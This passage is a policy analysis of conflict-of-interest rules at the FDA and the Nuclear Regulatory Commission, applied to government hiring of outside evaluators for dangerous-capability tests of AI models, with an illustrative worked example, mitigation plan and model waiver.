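FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A committee has about ten standing members on average, and FDA often adds temporary members for a particular meeting. The members vote, but FDA makes the final decision. Members count as government employees while they serve, so federal ethics law bars them from matters in which they have a financial interest. FDA can waive the bar if it decides that the need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest.

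The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has often wanted advisers who need a conflict-of-interest waiver, because drug companies hire the same specialists. *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma.

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings of FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. FDA kept members out of meetings altogether in only about 1 percent of cases.

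The researchers then looked at 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular product. They removed the votes of members with conflicts and counted again. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8, but the result never changed. Members with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting.

This difference came from members with ties to a competitor of the company seeking approval (the sponsor), who were 20 percent more likely to support the drug even though it was a rival's product. Ties to the sponsor had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings had votes that could reveal one. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with ties to any drug company may tend to view the industry favorably.

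Members with conflicts of interest can decide a committee's recommendation. In 2005, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes in the drugs' favor, compared with 56 percent for the other members. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

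Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed a much larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The odds of a vote for the sponsor (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor as for members with no ties. If members without ties voted yes 60 percent of the time, members tied only to the sponsor would do so about 69 percent of the time. For members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone, the odds were almost five times as high, which would mean voting yes about 88 percent of the time on the same assumption.

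Members with ties to both sides had an odds ratio of 1.16, which Pham-Kanter could not distinguish from no effect. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who took speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely to favor the sponsor than members with no ties.

These results are decent evidence that exclusive ties are associated with favorable votes, but they are weaker evidence than often assumed that several ties are safer than one. For members with ties to both sides, the published figures imply a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes both no bias and 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the association disappears when an expert has several clients.

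Other studies disagree about whether conflicts affect members' votes. A 2009 study commissioned by the FDA found no significant relationship. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members mixed.

The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. This may be because companies pay people who already like their drug. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor flew a speaker in. Such selection is a concern for AI evaluation too, since a developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one it expects to be sympathetic. The FDA chooses its committee members and reviews their finances, which may help explain why their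 ties seem to matter less.

### Whether FDA could have found substitutes

The FDA paid Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, to find out whether equally expert advisers without conflicts existed. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) began with 124 standing members at 16 meetings. They gave each member a score between 0 and 1, based on years of experience, years of clinical work, and numbers of publications and citations.

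The 32 members with waivers had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the other 92. The gap equals about 260 extra publications, or nearly 14 extra years of experience. This supports the thin-market argument, but the way FDA grants waivers probably explains some of the gap. A waiver for a conflicted expert with a modest record would be hard to justify, so FDA had reason to save waivers for distinguished people. Also, the score measures general eminence, which may have little to do with the drug under discussion.

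The researchers next looked for people who could have replaced 17 conflicted participants in the four meetings with the most waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, whose average score was 0.54. FDA staff searched the candidates' published papers for financial disclosures. They found direct conflicts for 32, indirect conflicts for 5, no statement either way for 3, and statements of no conflict for 30. In principle, those 30 were enough to replace the conflicted participants in every field except pharmacology.

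Ackerley and colleagues nevertheless called a conflict-free committee "speculative". When FDA ran the same search on the 17 people it already knew had conflicts, it found that 3 had published statements of no conflict, so some of the 30 promising candidates would also have needed waivers. Nobody had asked the candidates whether they would serve, and the researchers expected the extra screening to be slow and expensive.

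Their caution seems a little overdone. If all 70 candidates had conflicts and the search missed them at the same rate, it would have found about 12 statements of no conflict. It found 30, so some candidates probably had none, although 17 people are too few for a reliable error rate. According to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007), several public interest groups reanalyzed the study and told FDA's commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified advisers without conflicts. FDA also had a stake in the study's findings. It worried about losing its best advisers, it paid for the study, and its staff helped write the part on replacements.

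FDA staff and former advisory committee members told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that FDA and industry wanted the same leading experts. But GAO's 2008 report, *FDA Advisory Committees*, noted that FDA preferred to recruit by word of mouth and that wider outreach might have made recruitment easier. An agency that asks only the AI evaluators it already knows will have the same problem.

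### The cap on waivers

The 2007 law allowed a waiver only if a committee needed the person's "essential expertise". FDA also had to publish its reasons for the waiver and the type and size of the person's interest, usually at least 15 days before the meeting. FAR 9.503 does not require a contracting officer to publish this information.

The same law capped waivers. In the text published by the Government Publishing Office, the cap for fiscal 2008 was 95 percent of the rate at which FDA had granted waivers in 2007, and it fell by five points a year to 75 percent in fiscal 2012. Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012) puts the 2012 cap at 11.5 percent of members, which implies a 2007 rate of about 15 percent. Congress removed the cap that year after complaints that committee vacancies could slow drug approvals. Vacancy rates had reached 24 percent in fiscal 2012, according to Pink Sheet's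 *Conflict of Interest Reform*.

More than a decade after the cap on waivers was removed, FDA was neither granting more waivers nor filling more seats, which suggests that the cap had not been keeping seats empty. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* lists 12 waivers for 449 participants, or less than 3 percent, down from 23 waivers the year before. Vacancies rose from 21 to 28 percent over the same year.

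FDA also recorded why some of the 762 people it contacted about serving at meetings in fiscal 2024 did not take part. Potential conflicts ruled out 49 of them, and 264 did not serve for other reasons. The figure of 49 probably understates the effect of the conflict rules, because FDA screens members' finances before appointing them and some conflicted experts will never have applied. FDA officials have also blamed strict conflict rules for their trouble filling seats. Still, relaxing the rules would have added at most 49 of the 313 people who did not serve.

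The shortage also varied by specialty. FDA ended the year with 146 empty seats, although 369 qualified people had said they were willing to serve. A new committee on digital health drew 300 nominations and filled all nine of its seats, while the committee on obstetric, reproductive and urologic drugs had seven vacancies and one nominee. As the market for AI evaluators grows, it may likewise have plenty of experts overall but almost none in particular specialties.

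The best evidence that excluding conflicted experts has a downside comes from *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019). The paper found that a law that effectively excluded conflicted members from committees that vote on drug approvals sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. Votes for approval also rose, although one would expect them to fall if conflicted members had been pushing drugs through. The loss of expertise is a reason to worry about a strict ban. The change in votes is harder to interpret, because the committees considered different drugs before and after the law, and a vote for approval may be correct.

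The official count of waivers also misses some ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. FDA treats such ties as a matter of appearances and can authorize them separately from waivers. It has issued these authorizations at 27 percent of meetings and has never published them. An agency could likewise report very few waivers for AI evaluators if it did not count free computing or early access to models as conflicts.

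FDA has recently asked its committees for less advice. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 41 days of committee meetings in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026) say FDA decided in September 2025 to phase out committee reviews of individual drug applications, which it considered too time-consuming. In July 2026, FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts on a peptide panel, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. On 30 September, FDA announced a nationwide drive to recruit committee members. It is too early to know whether wider recruitment will work better than waivers did.

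### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Until 1975, a single agency promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress then split it in two, and the national laboratories went to the side that promoted nuclear power, which later became the Energy Department. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had to get much of its outside technical help from those laboratories or from companies that also worked for reactor owners.

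The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1978 conflict statute requires anyone seeking a contract for research, evaluation or technical support to disclose possible conflicts. The Commission can sign the contract if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided it. Otherwise, it can sign only if it determines that doing so is in the best interests of the United States and includes conditions to mitigate the conflict.

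This is stricter than FAR 9.503, which does not require mitigation. The Commission's own acquisition rules have long narrowed the exception further by requiring that the work be vital, that nobody without a conflict can do it satisfactorily, and that the Commission can neutralize the conflict by reviewing the work. An official who wanted to waive an AI evaluator's conflict would do well to check the same three conditions.

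The statute also covers more kinds of agreement than the FAR. Counsel Stack's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* shows that the duty to disclose applies to any "contract, agreement, or other arrangement". A similar law for AI would apply to evaluators who help the government under research agreements, which subpart 9.5 does not cover.

In 2005, Congress loosened the statute for the Energy Department and the operators of its facilities, which include the national laboratories. According to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2210a*, the Commission may hire them despite a conflict if it determines that the conflict "cannot be mitigated" and that there is "adequate justification" to proceed anyway. Congress seems to have accepted the argument that there are too few alternative suppliers, and dropped the requirement for mitigating conditions for those that would be hardest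 to replace.

The statute does not require an annual count of exceptions like FDA's, so it is hard to say how often the Commission has used either one. The Commission does depend on the laboratories. For example, Sandia develops the computer model that the Commission uses to study severe reactor accidents, and Oak Ridge develops the Commission's software for analyzing nuclear fuel and radiation. Both laboratories also work for the Energy Department, which supports the development of new reactors.

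The Commission can accept this partly because it has more than 2,000 employees, including many engineers who can question a laboratory's results. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has far less capacity to do this. If Congress copied the laboratory exception for AI without also paying for reviewers, an agency could hire a laboratory to test an OpenAI model even though the laboratory depends on OpenAI's models, and have few people able to check the result.

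### What carries over to AI evaluation

FDA's experience weakens the claim that excluding conflicted experts leaves nobody to serve. Ackerley and colleagues found plausible substitutes in about two weeks of work, and the committees kept meeting when waivers became rare. But medicine has far more experts than AI evaluation does. Thousands of doctors and scientists publish on a major disease, many of them at universities. In AI evaluation, excluding every organization with ties to AI developers might leave only government bodies.

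FDA's approach seems more applicable when the official needs people rather than firms. FDA hires its advisers individually, as temporary government employees. An agency could hire virologists or security researchers in the same way to write test questions, read transcripts or question an evaluator's conclusions. Each would still need an ethics review, but many would have no stake in an AI developer. However, they could not easily replace a firm that has the software and staff to run a large test.

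A conflicted adviser on an FDA committee probably does less harm than a conflicted firm would in an AI evaluation. The adviser has one vote among ten or more and judges evidence that everyone in the room can see and that FDA's own scientists have reviewed. A firm that tests a model produces the evidence itself, and no colleagues can outvote it. The modest effects in the voting studies should therefore not reassure an official who plans to rely on a single evaluator.

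Drug companies also have less control than AI developers over who judges their products. To sell a new drug, a company must give FDA its data, and FDA decides who sits on the advisory committee. A drug company therefore can't create a shortage of unconflicted advisers the way an AI developer can by limiting access to its models.

This difference affects whether ties to several developers would bias an evaluator less than a tie to one. In drug approval, the sponsor's gain is often a competitor's loss, so an adviser paid by both has reasons to lean each way. The same would be true if an agency asked an evaluator to rank OpenAI's model against Google's while both companies paid it similar fees. But if the agency asks whether OpenAI's model is dangerous, Google may also want a lenient standard for its own next model. An evaluator paid by several developers could then have more reason to be lenient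 than an evaluator paid by one. Lurie and colleagues' surprising finding that advisers with ties to competitors favored the drug would fit this pattern, though it is too weak to prove much.

Having several clients makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. An evaluator that gets 12 percent of its income from OpenAI would probably survive a quarrel with it, but one that gets 60 percent might not. This protection fails if other developers also stop hiring an evaluator that has published a harsh report, or stop giving it access to their models.

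If every evaluator that can test OpenAI's model has ties to OpenAI, one with many clients is probably a better choice than one that works only for OpenAI. The kind of tie also matters. Kanter said in a later talk, reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, that advisers who did research for several competing companies voted no differently from those with no ties. But her 2014 study found the largest effect among advisers on the sponsor's own advisory boards. By analogy, an evaluator whose founder advises OpenAI's management deserves more suspicion than one that sells the same test to five developers.

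## A worked example: choosing evaluators for a dangerous-capability test

Suppose a federal agency must find out whether an unreleased AI model could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks, such as breaking into a power company's network. Developer D, which built the model, plans to release it in ten weeks. The numbers in this hypothetical case are illustrative unless a source is named.

The agency finds three candidates through market research. Firm A, a rival developer, has the most skilled testers. It also supplies a search tool for the product that D will build on the model, and it earns a fee on each sale. Firm B is a testing company paid by several developers, including D. Laboratory C has no ties to any developer but is less skilled than the other two.

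### Finding a danger and reporting it

A tester can fail to find a danger, or find it and not report it. Let *s* be the chance that a tester finds a real danger, and *r* the chance that it reports a danger it has found. The agency then hears about a real danger with probability *s* × *r*. Accounting researchers have long used the same idea. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) quotes a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that auditors discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it.

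| Tester (illustrative) | Finds a real danger (*s*) | Reports it once found (*r*) | Agency hears of it (*s* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

B ranks first although it is neither the most skilled nor the most independent. A beats C only if 0.9 × *r* is more than 0.6, so A needs an *r* above about 0.67. The agency's guess of 0.7 is barely above that. B needs an *r* above 0.75 to beat C.

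These rankings depend heavily on *r*, which nobody can measure in advance. The Gujarat pollution audits roughly show how low it can go. In Duflo and colleagues' figures, the regulator heard about at most 12 percent of the particle readings over the limit (7 percent reported, against 59 percent found by checkers). B should do better because the agency, not D, would pay for this test, but 0.9 is optimistic for a company that wants more work from D.

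A conflict can also reduce *s*, because a tester that stops searching early may never find anything it would want to hide. Rajgopal and colleagues classified the failings alleged in 294 American enforcement cases and lawsuits over company audits. The most common was failing to gather enough sound evidence, alleged in 200 cases, while lack of independence from the client was alleged in 122. Most of the cases were settled, so these failings were not proven. Still, they suggest that an official should worry about weak searching at least as much as about suppressed findings. The value of *s* should reflect what the firm will probably find in this test, which may be less than it could find at its best. If A's conflict cut its *s* from 0.9 to 0.8, its result would drop to 0.56, below C's.

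### What a firewall would change

A offers to put its testers behind an information firewall. The firewall would not change A's stake in the result, so *r* stays at 0.7 and A's chance of reporting a real danger stays at 0.63. If the firewall also cut the testers off from A's engineers, *s* might fall to 0.8, which would lower that chance to 0.56.

The example assumes that barring A's executives from the work leaves *r* unchanged. This follows GAO's reasoning about impaired objectivity, but no one has measured the effect. Even if barring them raised *r* a little, *r* would have to reach 0.8 for A to match B.

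### Hiring two testers

The agency could hire two testers and act on a danger that either one reports, so it would miss a danger only if both failed to report it. B fails to report a danger 28 percent of the time and C 40 percent. If their errors are independent, both fail 11.2 percent of the time (0.28 × 0.40), and the agency learns of the danger the other 88.8 percent. With A and C, also assuming independence, it would learn of the danger 85.2 percent of the time (1 − 0.37 × 0.40).

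B's and C's errors will probably not be independent. If they use the same testing software and the same published methods for getting a model to perform well, both will miss any ability those methods don't bring out. Suppose C never finds a danger that B misses. B finds 80 percent of dangers, reports 72 percent and keeps quiet about 8 percent. C finds three-quarters of what B finds, so it would recover 6 of those 8 points. Together they would report 0.78 of dangers, compared with 0.888 if their errors were independent.

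The same assumption lowers the figure for the pair A and C only to 0.81, which puts that pair ahead of B and C. A misses few dangers but withholds many, and an honest second tester using the same methods can find much of what A withholds. The case for pairing C with B rather than A therefore depends partly on C working differently from B. The agency can encourage this by giving C its own tools and specialists and by not showing it B's results.

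Hiring C as well as B also protects the agency if it has overestimated B's *r*. If B's *r* were 0.5 instead of 0.9, B alone would reach only 0.40, but B and C together would still reach 0.76, assuming their errors are independent.

The official can use the same arithmetic to decide where to spend money. Making B perfectly honest would raise the pair's figure from 0.888 to 0.92. Improving C's *s* from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise it almost as much, to 0.916, and adding specialists to C may be easier than making B perfectly honest.

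### False alarms

So far the calculation favors testers that report a lot of danger. A rival may gain from an adverse finding that delays D's release, so the agency also has to consider how often each tester would report a danger that isn't there.

A's two interests could bias its reports in opposite directions. If the fees from D's product matter more to A, it might report only 40 percent of the dangers it finds and raise a false alarm on 2 percent of safe models. If the rivalry matters more, it might report every danger it finds and raise a false alarm on 18 percent of safe models. The agency cannot tell which interest will matter more, and giving the two cases equal weight produces the *r* of 0.7 used above and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The assumed false-alarm rates for the other firms are 3 percent for B and 5 percent for C, whose testers are more likely to misread a result.

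The table applies these rates to 1,000 tests like this one, in which 200 of the models are dangerous. It assumes that the testers' errors are independent and counts a report from any tester.

| Testers (illustrative) | Real dangers reported, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 | Chance the model is dangerous if nobody reports a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 80 | 9.3% |
| B | 144 | 24 | 6.7% |
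| C | 120 | 40 | 9.5% |
| A and C | 170 | 116 | 4.1% |
| B and C | 178 | 63 | 2.9% |
| A, B and C | 192 | 137 | 1.2% |

Adding C to B catches about 34 more dangers but raises 39 more false alarms. That is worthwhile for serious cyberattacks, particularly since officials can repeat a reported attack to see whether it works. Adding A as well catches 14 more dangers and raises 74 more false alarms. Judged by these numbers alone, adding A is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, which it could well be. But D would have to give an unreleased model to a competitor, and the agency would have to waive a much larger conflict. It makes more sense to hire B and C, and to invite A to report any attack it discovers after the release.

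A clean result from B and C would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 3 percent, or to nearly 6 percent if their methods overlap completely. Officials should not describe either figure as proof of safety.

### The conflict analysis

The contracting officer submits the written analysis for approval with a draft provision for the solicitation. Under *FAR Overhaul*, that provision must state the nature of the conflict, any proposed limit on the contractor's future work, and whether the terms are negotiable. The officer writes the first version from market research and revises it when the bids arrive.

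For the substance, the officer can borrow the risk factors in the January 2025 Federal Register proposal. They include how severe the conflict is, whether it would arise once or twice or throughout the contract, and how much a biased result would harm the agency's mission. The proposal also warns that a firm's professional standards are not a mitigation strategy by themselves, which would be a fair answer if B offered only its code of conduct. The analysis might read:

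> Firm A competes with D and earns a fee when D's product sells. Both interests affect the whole test, so A cannot step aside from the conflicted part and still do useful work, and a firewall would not change either interest. We recommend against hiring A. Firm B received $2.4 million of its $20 million income last year from D and $6.6 million from three other developers, and it hopes for more work from all four. This impairs its objectivity throughout the test. Running fixed problems takes little judgment, but deciding how hard to push the model takes a great deal, and officials can check that only in part. B would also see secret test problems that its clients would value, but a firewall can deal with that conflict. Laboratory C disclosed no past, present or planned interest in any developer, but its skill is limited. A biased finding of no danger could lead the government to leave power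 companies unprepared. We recommend hiring B under a mitigation plan and C for a separate test, and requesting a waiver for the part of B's judgment that we cannot check.

### A mitigation plan for firm B

Subpart 9.5 does not list what a mitigation plan must contain, so most of the terms below are good practice. They bind B once the officer puts them in the contract.

| Term (illustrative) | Status |
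|---|---|
| B signs an agreement with D to protect D's proprietary information, and the officer obtains a copy | Required for advisory and assistance services, which probably include this test |
| That agreement lets B tell the government everything it finds, without D's approval | Good practice |
| B takes no new work from D until 12 months after its report | Good practice; if the agency uses this term, the solicitation must state what it covers and when it ends |
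| Agency staff write the 200 test problems and set the pass mark before B sees the model | Good practice |
| B's staff who see the problems do no work for developers while the problems remain in use | Good practice |
| B spends at least 600 expert hours on the test, and the agency pays for computing separately | Good practice |
| The agency receives every transcript as each run ends | Good practice |
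| J. Kowalski, the agency's head of cyber testing, reviews the work in weeks 3 and 6 and repeats 40 problems | Good practice |
| B earns a bonus if its results match the repeat runs, whether or not they show a danger | Good practice |
| B discloses any new interest within five days, including talks about a sale or a job | Good practice; the January 2025 proposal has a similar five-day rule |
| B reports every breach of the plan, including breaches by government staff, and proposes a remedy | Good practice; the proposal would require it |

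The bonus is worth paying only if there are repeat runs. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. If Kowalski has no time to repeat the problems, the agency should drop the bonus and spend the money on another reviewer.

The status labels follow the overhauled text that agencies now apply, and the pending rewrite of Part 9 could change them.

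### A model waiver

The plan lets B decide which approaches to try beyond the fixed problems and when to give up, and the waiver covers that discretion. The waiver's figures are illustrative, and each of its paragraphs ends by stating that paragraph's legal status.

> **Request.** The contracting officer asks the head of the contracting activity to waive FAR 9.505(a) so that firm B can test developer D's model for its ability to help with serious cyberattacks. (Required: a written request.)
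>
> **Extent of the conflict.** D supplied 12 percent of B's income last year, and three other developers supplied 33 percent. B needs D's consent to test D's future models. Under the attached plan, B could still search less thoroughly than it is able to, and officials might not notice. (Required.)
>
> **Government's interest.** Without B, the agency would rely on laboratory C, which we estimate would report a real danger 60 percent of the time. With B, we estimate between 78 and 89 percent. Applying the rule here would not be in the government's interest. (The finding is required; the estimates are good practice.)
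>
> **Alternatives.** The agency approached six other evaluators and offered each one computing, help with model access and sponsorship for a clearance. None could start within ten weeks. (Good practice; the January 2025 proposal would require the agency to explain why other methods of addressing the conflict are inadequate or not feasible.)
>
> **Limits.** This waiver covers one model and one contract. It ends on 30 June 2027 or when the agency accepts B's report, whichever comes first. (Good practice.)
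>
> **Checker.** J. Kowalski will check B's work, may order more runs, and will report directly to the official who signs this waiver. (Good practice.)
>
> **Withdrawal.** The waiver lapses if B accepts new work from D, withholds a transcript, or fails to correct a breach of the plan within five days. B must then stop testing and hand over all its records. (Good practice.)
>
> **Notice to readers.** Every copy of B's report will state that D is a client of B and that a finding of no danger is not conclusive. (Good practice.)
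>
> **Decision.** Approved by the head of the contracting activity. (Required: approval at this level or higher, with the request and decision kept in the contract file.)

The contract has to repeat the withdrawal terms because B did not sign the waiver, and a lapsed waiver does not by itself oblige B to stop work.

The official who approves the waiver should look hardest at the estimates, because they make the decision look more exact than it is, and an officer who wants B could easily choose figures that favor it. As a safeguard, the official could have Kowalski write down the values of *s* and *r* before seeing the bids. The official could also ask how low B's *r* would have to be before the agency preferred C alone. On these figures, adding B never reduces the chance of hearing about a real danger, so the stronger objections to B are its cost, its false alarms and the false comfort readers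 may take from a second clean report.

### Signs that the plan is failing

Missing records are probably the earliest sign. Kowalski should ask for an explanation if transcripts arrive late, or if B abandons runs shortly after the model makes progress. B may also be skipping work, as some of Gujarat's auditors probably did, if it bids far below the price of 600 expert hours or bills for them without matching transcripts.

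Another sign is a set of results just on the safe side of a limit, like the many Gujarat readings slightly under the legal limit. If B's scores in several categories of attack all land just below the pass mark, and Kowalski's repeat runs score higher, chance is a poor explanation. The test should stop if nearly all the mismatches favor D.

C's findings provide a separate check. If C, which is less skilled, finds an attack that B missed, Kowalski should read B's transcripts to see whether B tried anything similar. B may have had bad luck, but it may also have come close and given up.

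A long run of clean reports is weaker evidence against B's honesty than it seems. With the illustrative rates above, an honest B would report a danger in about 17 percent of tests, so it would have a 16 percent chance of reporting nothing in ten tests in a row. The chance for twenty in a row is below 3 percent, so after twenty clean reports the agency should give B a model with a known dangerous ability to see whether B finds it.

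The agency can also let the plan fail. Kowalski may get other duties and miss the week 3 review, or the officer may extend the waiver in June because nobody has looked for another tester since January. If B's disclosures stop arriving, the officer should ask B about new clients and job offers before assuming there are none.
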